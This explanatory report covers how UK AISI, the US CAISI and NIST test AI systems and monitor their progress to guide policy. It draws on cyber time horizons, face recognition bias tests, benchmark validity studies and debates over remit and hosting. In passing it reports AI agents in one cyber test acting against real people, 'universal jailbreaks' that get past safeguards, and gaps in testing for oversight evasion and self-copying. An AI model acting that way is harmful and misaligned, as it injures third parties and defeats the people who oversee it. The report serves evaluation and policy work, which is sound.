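# How governments and national laboratories monitor AI systems to inform policy

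## What it means for a government to monitor AI

Some governments now test advanced AI models repeatedly and collect data on how people use AI and what harm it does, so that they can base policy on evidence. The main testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of Britain's science department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which changed its name in autumn 2026. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement laboratory.

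UK AISI's tests of hacking ability are a typical case of government monitoring. The institute keeps a set of self-contained cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. From a model's successes and failures, it calculates a time horizon, the length of task, measured in expert working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, in this case 80%. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026.

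One test of one model would have shown only how skilled that model was. The institute needed a series of tests to see that the pace of progress was changing, and it wants governments to know that pace when they prepare. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes security advice for British businesses.

The test was also nearly too easy to measure the two newest models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the institute could not measure the limit of its ability. UK AISI has since built harder "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack through many connected steps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt.

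### Terms

The basic vocabulary draws heavily on Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published two years before either institute began work. They use "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a defined question, and "monitoring" to mean repeating a measurement over time so that changes become visible. The 16-minute figure is an example of measurement, and the series of estimates from November 2025 onwards is an example of monitoring.

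A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model loses this status as better ones appear. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold.

Evaluators distinguish pre-deployment tests, which they run before a company releases a model to users, from post-deployment tests and observations, which come after. The release date is not an entirely firm boundary, because a model can change after it is tested. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before deployment and later got stronger results from a newer version of the same model, including the first success by any model on one range.

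Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through tools, prompting and computing budget, and it can change results a great deal. For its time horizons, UK AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and gives it only simple supporting software. The institute accepts that these limits understate what the models can do, but they make results comparable between models. Without the token cap, recent models succeed so often that no time horizon can be calculated. On its ranges, the institute has allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that even larger budgets would help.

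Safeguards are measures a developer adds so that a model refuses or blocks harmful use. The OpenAI models that solved the hardest range ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. Those results therefore show what the models can do without these safeguards, but give little evidence of what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

### The 2021 argument

Jess Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic when they wrote their proposal. Their examples from that time were Clearview AI's facial recognition, deepfake video, biased image and language systems, and recommendation engines that push viewers towards extreme material. They argued that in such cases companies had put a technology into wide use while governments were still trying to understand it.

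Whittlestone and Clark gave two reasons for governments to monitor AI. First, companies develop and deploy AI faster than governments can make rules for it. Second, officials know much less than the companies do about what the systems can do and where they are used, so a bad deployment takes officials by surprise and they legislate in a hurry. In other areas, governments rely on regularly collected data, such as inflation figures for managing the economy and traffic counts for planning roads. For AI, they mostly convened experts, which Whittlestone and Clark called "too ad-hoc and slow".

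They accepted that an expert panel can be the best tool where very little is known, or where a field has just changed several times quickly. But somebody has to notice that a panel is needed and decide what to ask it, and they thought that for AI this usually requires already having a continuous flow of data.

Monitoring AI requires something to measure, and Whittlestone and Clark argued that researchers already produce it routinely, in published papers and in benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compare systems. They also thought it possible to foresee progress. The technologies then causing trouble had been in research for more than a decade, and studies of "scaling laws" had begun to relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. A government that had followed image recognition through the 2010s could have investigated the technology's biases before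 products using it spread.

Whittlestone and Clark gave several reasons for civil servants to do this work rather than leave it to universities and consultancies. They expected staff inside government to produce figures that fit actual policy decisions, because the government would set the objectives and the people measuring would talk to the people deciding. They also wanted the public sector to gain people who understand the technology and can advise other departments. And a government that owns its datasets and tools can apply them to a new question without asking a contractor. Outside specialists could still do part of the work, as long as government set the aims and kept the core infrastructure. Whittlestone and Clark saw a risk that the measurement body would have no connection to the officials who make decisions, so they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each for a policy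 team that had asked for the answer.

If governments built nothing, they predicted, some version of three things would follow:

- Companies would use the gap to deploy AI that harms third parties, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
- The gap in knowledge between governments and companies would widen, deployments would surprise policymakers, and hurried, ill-informed laws would result.
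- Others would fill the gap, most likely bodies with private funding whose measurements served narrow commercial interests.

These predictions are hard to score because they give no dates or quantities. They also assume that governments build no monitoring capacity, and two governments started building it from 2023. They are more useful as a list of symptoms to look for in a country without that capacity.

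Current practice also involves much more access to companies' models than Whittlestone and Clark proposed. They imagined governments examining what any customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' intellectual property. The one exception they discussed was security, where they thought companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats. That exception has become a large part of the work, as UK AISI now tests unreleased models and models with their safeguards turned off, neither of which a customer can get.

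### NIST's face recognition tests

Whittlestone and Clark could cite NIST's tests of face recognition software, which began in the 1990s, as one existing programme that did roughly what they wanted. The programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test from 1999 until July 2023, when NIST split it into one evaluation for recognising people and another for other kinds of face analysis, such as estimating age. Until 2017 NIST held a round of tests every two to four years. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) reports that companies then asked for more frequent tests because the technology was improving quickly, and that NIST began to accept some kinds of algorithm at any time.

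Developers anywhere in the world can enter NIST's face recognition tests for free. A developer signs a participation agreement, fits its software to NIST's published interface, runs it through a validation package, encrypts the result and sends NIST a download link. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* sets out these steps for the video tests. The software does not have to be on sale. NIST runs it on photographs it holds, and the developer agrees in advance that NIST may publish the results. In most tracks, a developer may submit again after four calendar months.

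The programme's best-known result concerns demographic differences. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and photographs of travellers at the border.

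Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. A false positive links two different people, while a false negative fails to link two pictures of the same person. The consequences of an error depend on the use. A false negative on a phone means the user has to try again, but a false positive in a search for visa fraud can lead to a false accusation or to deportation. Nearly all deployed systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody, so Grother and colleagues compared groups at a fixed threshold. They criticised academic studies that held the false positive rate constant, because this hides differences in false positives, which turned out to be the largest.

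False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and the elderly had more than the middle-aged. However, several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, and a few of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives. That last finding may be the most useful in the report for a government buying a system, because it means the government can choose one of those algorithms.

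Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the differences, and they used no images from the internet or surveillance cameras. They noted that no one had formally specified how large a difference is tolerable in any biometric application. NIST could measure the ratio, but whether a ratio of 10 is acceptable at a border is for policymakers to decide.

The choice of figures to publish also matters. Grother and colleagues observed that developers came to NIST mainly to reduce their overall false negative rate, and the agency planned to start reporting numbers that would encourage them to equalise false positive rates. The tables in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, report such numbers. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a match overall. It then lists the lowest and highest rates across regions of birth,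 age groups and sexes, and the ratio between the two.

Whittlestone and Clark classed the 2019 study as a periodic audit and wanted a continuous stream of such results. Part of that stream already existed, because NIST had been publishing demographic figures for one type of algorithm about once a month since 2017. The wider programme continues, with a new edition of NIST's report on one-to-one matching, including first-time entrants, released in March 2026 (Biometric Update, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*).

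NIST's face recognition testing programme has limits as a template for testing frontier AI. A face recognition algorithm does one job, every question has a known right answer, and the developer hands over a finished package, whereas a frontier model does thousands of jobs and its score depends on how hard the testers try. NIST has still applied part of the approach to AI models. In July 2026 it opened an AI Technology Evaluation that grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the test (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

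### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

- **2021:** Whittlestone and Clark publish their proposal.
- **November 2023:** Britain founds the AI Safety Institute.
- **February 2024:** The institute reports that it has begun pre-deployment testing.
- **April 2024:** It agrees to test models jointly with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had recently created within NIST.
- **November and December 2024:** The two institutes publish joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.
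- **February 2025:** The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute and keeps its initials.
- **June 2025:** The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.
- **December 2025:** UK AISI publishes its first Frontier AI Trends Report, drawing on two years of tests. It had evaluated more than 30 models by then and had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.
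- **June 2026:** The science committee of the US House of Representatives advances a bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.
- **August 2026:** UK AISI discloses that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. It pauses its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, by 1 October, is able to resume most of its testing.
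- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name is in use by 12 October, in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 29 September President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).
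- **November 2026:** The US centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
- **December 2026:** UK AISI reports that two models have solved its hardest cyber range.

### Licensing, audits and companies' own monitoring

A monitoring body finds out what a product does but, unlike a licensing authority, doesn't decide whether it may go on sale, and the sale need not wait for its findings. NIST is a non-regulatory agency and its face recognition tests are voluntary, as Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* explains, so a vendor with poor results can carry on selling. But many public and private buyers expect a NIST evaluation, and some write it into their contracts, so vendors can lose business over poor results even though no law requires the tests. For cars, the US government both monitors and regulates.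 Its road safety agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets binding standards. AI companies, by contrast, agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the US centre.

A compliance audit checks whether one product meets one set of rules on the day of the audit. Whittlestone and Clark counted this among the uses of monitoring, alongside directing research funding and giving early warning of risks. They also noted that a single audit goes out of date because developers keep changing their systems after release. For instance, the 2018 Gender Shades project tested commercial face analysis products once and found that they performed worse for some genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response, so the original figures no longer described it.

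AI companies also monitor their own users, mainly to catch people who break the terms of service. A company can see the requests users send to its models, which a government usually cannot. But it sees only its own customers, chooses what to disclose, and cannot check its figures against a competitor's. A government that wants to know whether a type of misuse is growing across the market has to collect comparable data from several companies or observe the misuse directly.

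## Choosing what to measure

An indicator is a quantity that a government tracks because a policy decision depends on it. Whittlestone and Clark advised officials to think first about what they need to know, for instance by asking each department, and then to look for an existing test or commission a new one. Officials can easily start with a test instead, because researchers have published hundreds of AI tests that anyone can run, but their developers may not have had a policy decision in mind. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study with developers of safety tests, found that they often had no feedback on how anyone was using their work.

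### From a decision to an indicator

Software patching is an example of how a decision can guide the choice of indicator. When a supplier publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs and attack anyone who has not installed it. AI models that are good at finding flaws this way leave hospitals and banks less time to install fixes. The figures below are invented for illustration, except for UK AISI's growth rates.

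1. Name the decision and who takes it. A health ministry and a bank regulator each set a maximum number of days for installing a serious fix. Both limits are now 14 days, and both bodies are considering three.
2. Find the uncertainty that is holding the decision up. Hurried updates sometimes break equipment, and officials have a fair idea how often. They do not know how easily an attacker with an AI model can turn a new fix into a working attack.
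3. Choose something observable that would reduce the uncertainty. Testers could give current models a sample of recent fixes and record the share for which a model builds a working attack within a day.
4. Decide how often to measure it. At UK AISI's earlier estimate of the doubling rate, models' cyber time horizon grows almost threefold in a year, and at its later one almost sixfold. A yearly test would soon be out of date, so the testers should repeat it every quarter and whenever a much stronger model appears.
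5. Work out what result would change the decision. Suppose that a successful attack costs a hospital 50 times as much as a failed update, that the shorter limit makes one more update in 200 fail, and that when an attack exists, the chance of its hitting a given hospital in the extra 11 days is one in 1,000. The shorter limit is then worth its cost once models can attack more than 10% of fixes. A bank that can rehearse updates on duplicate systems might see only one more failure in 1,000, which brings its threshold down to 2%.

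If the ministry commits in advance to act at 10%, that value becomes a trigger. The last step also shows whether the indicator is worth paying for. If no plausible result would change either limit, the ministry and the regulator should spend the money measuring something else.

The nearest published figure is the UK AI Security Institute's time horizon. Its rapid growth is a good reason for regulators to review the 14-day limit, but they can't use the time horizon to set a new limit because it doesn't measure how many fixes a model can exploit. Laboratory tests also don't show how often criminals attack hospitals in this way, so the one-in-1,000 figure would have to come from records of actual attacks.

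Sometimes the useful indicator is a comparison between two trends. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that if AI for attacking software was developing much faster than AI for defending it, a government might put more money into defence.

### Measurable quantities

In *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, listed what government could track. The list covers the inputs to AI systems, facts about the data and model, the processes developers follow, direct outputs and outcomes such as user numbers and accidents, and side effects on other people, such as pollution and loss of privacy. Whittlestone and Clark divided the field more simply into systems already in use and capabilities still in development. Both lists predate most government testing of frontier models, which has given more weight to how models behave and how well their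 safeguards hold. Together they give six kinds of quantity to measure.

| Quantity | Examples | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power, money, skilled staff | Who may soon be able to build a stronger model | What that model will be able to do |
| Capabilities | Success at exploiting software flaws | What a model can do when testers try hard | Whether anyone uses it for that |
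| Behaviour | How often a model deceives its user | What a model tends to do in the situations tested | What it does in situations nobody thought to test |
| Safeguards | Effort needed to get past a model's refusals | How hard misuse was for these testers | That no easier way round exists |
| Adoption | Share of hospitals using AI, and for which tasks | How many people a fault could affect | Whether the use does good or harm |
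| Harm | Reported accidents, frauds and unfair decisions | What has already gone wrong | Harm that nobody noticed or reported, or that is still to come |

Inputs can give the earliest warning, because a developer needs chips, data and staff before it has a model to test. Whittlestone and Clark thought a sharp fall in the cost of a type of dataset might mean products using it were close to market. The Ada Lovelace Institute called computing power a key indicator, since it shows which companies are likely to build highly capable systems. But computing power is only a rough guide to capability, because a developer that finds a more efficient training method gets a better model from the same chips.

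Governments are also best placed to improve the data on inputs. In 2023 the best public source was a database of more than 500 models kept by the research group Epoch. Its staff relied on what developers published and estimated the rest, so they missed unreleased models. Developers were also publishing less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that a government can require developers and cloud companies to report such figures in a standard form, and can receive commercial secrets that a company would not share with a rival or a university. It suggested that the British government start by asking the leading companies to report when they begin a large training run.

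Central government is less well placed to collect information on particular uses. The institute gave the example of automated diagnosis, where the regulators of medicines and of care providers already know the suppliers and how hospitals use their products.

Data on adoption and harm are closest to what most policies are meant to affect, but they are also the poorest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* acknowledges a lack of reliable data on how and why different sectors use advanced AI, and to what effect. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, collects news stories and user reports about harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected it to over-represent spectacular failures and miss minor faults that affect many people. The number of recorded incidents may also rise only because more people have heard of the database. There are better ways to collect usage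 and incident data, but they require companies or the public to cooperate.

Some fields of AI matter to policy but have no good measure of progress. Whittlestone and Clark gave robotics as an example, because experiments are expensive and physical conditions differ between laboratories. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a yearly contest for robots that pick items off shelves, then dropped it, apparently because progress was slower than the company had hoped. A government that tracks only what already has a score will tend to overlook fields like robotics.

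### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence of the property it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam for people without calculators, for instance, uses numbers that are easy to work with. A language model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles large numbers, which are harder for language models.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the tests in AI research meet this standard. The review started with 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keyword filtering, an AI screening step and manual review narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark.

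Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took their questions solely from easily available datasets. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistics to check whether differences between models could be due to chance.

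Two experts separately reviewed each of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the percentages are approximate. The sample also leaves out tests that companies and governments build for themselves. UK AISI's private tests may be better or worse than the published ones.

A benchmark with a weakness of this kind can still be useful. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a widely used problem set, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics. It becomes misleading when people treat the score as a measure of general logical reasoning. Models also did noticeably worse on new questions of the same type, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

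Researchers can check a test's validity by comparing it with other tests. Two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different properties should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) by running 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently.

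One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is often the only test of bias that companies report when they release a model. In a typical question, the model reads that John and Maria often go to the gym together and has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong because it assumes men are stronger or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias. A government that tracked bias with this score could see an improvement every year only because models were getting better at reasoning. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove that any of them is badly made, since "bias" may cover several properties that aren't correlated.

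The method of scoring can matter as much as the questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks that test whether a model helps with harmful requests, all based on the usage policies of major AI companies. Each has its own questions and its own scorer, an AI model with instructions on what counts as unsafe. They collected answers from 13 open models and ran every answer through all five scorers. On one set of questions, the share of answers judged unsafe ranged from 12% to 97%, depending on the scorer. The strictest scorer counted almost any reply to a forbidden question as unsafe, while the most lenient required specific harmful details.

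Either definition could be right for some purpose, but a minister who hears that a model is "97% unsafe" needs to know which one the testers used. The models at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there whichever test Khan and Hadfield-Menell used. Those in the middle moved more, one by nine places out of 13. The benchmarks agreed more on concrete harms such as fraud than on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

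A whole set of tests can also miss the property that matters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Those abilities are central to the fear that people could lose control of AI, and a government that relied on public benchmarks would have no data on them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor construct validity and the risk that developers game the tests. Companies seem to have reached a similar view. Industry staff interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* did not include published benchmarks among the safety evaluations they described as informing important decisions.

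### The dispute over scope

Governments disagree with many of their critics about which risks a national testing body should cover. One side wants it to measure a few severe risks in depth, mainly cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The other wants it to cover bias, jobs and harm to consumers as well.

Britain's AI Safety Institute began with a wide remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for evaluation: capabilities that could help people do deliberate harm, effects on society, the security of AI systems and their safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included bias, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

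The remit narrowed in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse at the centre of the institute's work and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Loss of control remained in the remit. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

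In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It did not mention bias, jobs, consumer harm or loss of control, but it gave CAISI the job of assessing rival countries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. CAISI's remit therefore narrowed on harm and expanded to include national advantage. Lutnick justified the change by saying that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

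Supporters of a narrow scope have a practical case. Some tests require secret knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and the UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run them. Testing bodies are also small. The AI Safety Institute said early on that it could not test every released model and would start with significant, plausible risks for which it had the skills or a suitable partner. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. Kyle also said that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias.

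Building even one specialised test can require an outside partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made with CAISI to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry.

Those who want a wide scope reply that the other harms are already happening. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact feared that if government stopped looking at the data used to train models, the largest internet platforms would make decisions about that data alone. Both spoke after the British announcement, in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government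 agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Birtwistle accepted that national security was an essential duty but also wanted government to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have similar doubts about the evidence. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers on AI ethics, which deal mostly with present social harms, with papers on AI safety. About three-quarters of the papers in each group discussed what counts as proof of a safety claim.

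The argument about secret knowledge is a good reason to give weapons tests to a government body first, but it doesn't justify ending government measurement of bias, such as NIST's tests of face recognition. Bias is harder to define in a chatbot, and the problems with BBQ suggest that companies and universities have not yet produced a dependable indicator on their own.

UK AISI continued to study some social questions. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a section on societal impacts in the institute's December 2025 trends report, covering political information, emotional support and the use of AI agents in finance. For that work, UK AISI surveyed 2,028 people about using AI for companionship and emotional support. Bias is the clearer gap, because the programmes Kyle named in his letter support technical and social remedies for bias and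 the responsible adoption of AI, and he did not describe either as measuring bias in frontier models over time.

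## Choosing who runs the programme

A testing body needs people who understand the models, clearance to see secrets, freedom to report unwelcome results, pay that attracts staff from industry, and access to the officials who make decisions. Some of these needs conflict. A body close to ministers gets their attention more easily, but they can also pressure it. Which needs matter most depends on the body's remit. Britain and the United States narrowed the remits of their testing bodies towards hacking and weapons in 2025, which makes staff with security clearance more valuable. A body that measured bias or effects on jobs would gain more from openness.

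Governments have tried at least five kinds of host.

| Host | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Pay and hiring | Closeness to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry (UK AISI) | Broad, with over 100 technical staff | Good, through security partners | Weak on paper | Allowances on top of civil service pay | Very close |
| Measurement laboratory (CAISI, within NIST) | Strong in test design, but a small AI team | Limited without other agencies | Strong by tradition, weaker in 2026 | Small budget | Distant by design |
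| Security agency (the US National Security Agency) | Deep in hacking and codes, narrower elsewhere | The best of the five | Outsiders cannot check its work | Large workforce, already cleared | Close to security officials |
| Regulator with a scientific service (EU AI Office and Joint Research Centre) | Law and science | Weak, since member states hold most secrets | Both bodies belong to the European Commission | EU pay scales, many fixed-term contracts | The regulator itself decides |
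| Consortium of public bodies (France's INESIA) | Broad, but spread across members | Good, through its security members | Varies by member | Members' existing staff | Close to the prime minister's office |

### A unit inside a ministry

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised another £120 million, nearly twice the institute's annual budget (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

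The AI Security Institute supplements civil service pay with a "technical allowance". Its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the amounts. Staff at the lowest advertised level earn £65,000 to £75,000, of which £39,850 is base salary. Those at the highest earn £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance. Leading AI companies pay senior researchers far more, so the institute also offers early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and influence over policy.

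Security clearance slows hiring. The advertised post requires government vetting, and candidates should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years to be vetted. The institute sponsors people who don't yet have clearance, but the residence rule still excludes many specialists from abroad whom the institute might want to hire.

The main strength of this arrangement is its closeness to decisions. During 2025 the institute ran briefings and exercises with national security partners to help teams across government plan for new AI capabilities (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Its director at the time, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His successors also have access to the top of government. On 30 November 2026 the institute published its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*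 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Henry de Zoete had earlier advised another prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on AI.

The institute has much less formal independence. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report, DSIT (2026) named two parts of the ministry as functionally independent, the Government Office for Science and a council that advises on regulation, but not UK AISI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he wanted to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, but two years later it was still inside the ministry. Meanwhile, DSIT has absorbed the broadband agency and the UK Space Agency since November 2025.

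The ministry also promotes the industry that the institute tests. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that when she gave up both full-time posts, the AI minister credited her with building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, which are meant to attract investment. She therefore had a conflict of interest, even if it never affected a test, because she helped both to look for dangers in AI and to bring in money for it.

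UK AISI also depends on the companies. Developers give it early access voluntarily, and the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with the institute. It shares data and publishes jointly with Google DeepMind. Several of its senior scientists used to work at these companies, which is hard to avoid when so few people have the skills. The institute has still reported faults. Beaumont wrote that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request.

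*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. If Parliament gave UK AISI the power to block a model, its findings would have more influence, but companies might share less with it voluntarily. The institute would then need a legal right of access.

### A measurement laboratory

NIST is a good place for an AI testing centre because its face recognition programme gave it long experience of designing tests that competing companies accept. It is also not a regulator, so developers can show it flawed products without risking a fine. However, few of NIST's measurement experts know how to build a weapon, so its AI centre, CAISI, has to work with other agencies on its most sensitive subjects.

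CAISI struggled in 2026. It receives $10 million a year, which would cover fifty employees at $200,000 each and leave nothing for computing. Pay is probably not the main problem, since the ceiling for most of the US civil service was $195,200 in 2025, close to the top salary at UK AISI. But CAISI has far less money to hire with than UK AISI.

The centre's leadership also kept changing. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, ABC News reported. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman still held both jobs in November, by which time the centre had stopped publishing its research.

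By the autumn, it was hard to tell who was in charge of the centre. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. That month President Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal AI policy. Including Lutnick and Raman, five senior officials had some authority over a very small organisation.

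Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House link was informal. Critics of the move fear that political staff will influence judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that the centre will soften or withhold findings that embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work.

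Supporters of the move argue that a small office three levels down in the Commerce Department is easy to ignore. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions. Supporters also hope that a more prominent centre would get more money. Britain offers some evidence for this, since UK AISI has had both the backing of the prime minister's office and a large budget.

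But the British institute's position is also more open. Its place in the ministry is official, its budget is public, and its directors published their letter to the prime minister on their website. Anonymous former officials disclosed CAISI's new reporting line. An informal line carries most of the risk of political influence that a formal one does, with less of the benefit, because no named official has to defend the centre's budget or explain why a finding disappeared. Despite its closeness to the White House, CAISI still had no permanent director by early November and had not resumed publishing.

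An institution can stay strong through turnover. UK AISI also lost its director in 2026, and its chief technology officer stopped working there full-time, but it still had more than 100 technical staff and kept publishing tests. Having that many staff let it cope with a change in leadership much better than CAISI could.

Congress could prevent a later secretary from closing CAISI by memo if it passed a bill to establish the centre in law. The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would also authorise funding, Roll Call reported. It would not guarantee any money, though, because Congress provides funds through separate laws. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

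### A security agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. It has the staff and classified knowledge to judge whether a model would help a serious attacker.

The NSA's role in AI testing grew quickly in 2026. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but he did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that by December the agency was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them.

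A case involving encryption shows what a security agency can do with a secret finding. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause, and the NSA warned the public sooner than they had anticipated. A measurement laboratory given the same news could not have judged the intelligence risk or warned the public with the same authority.

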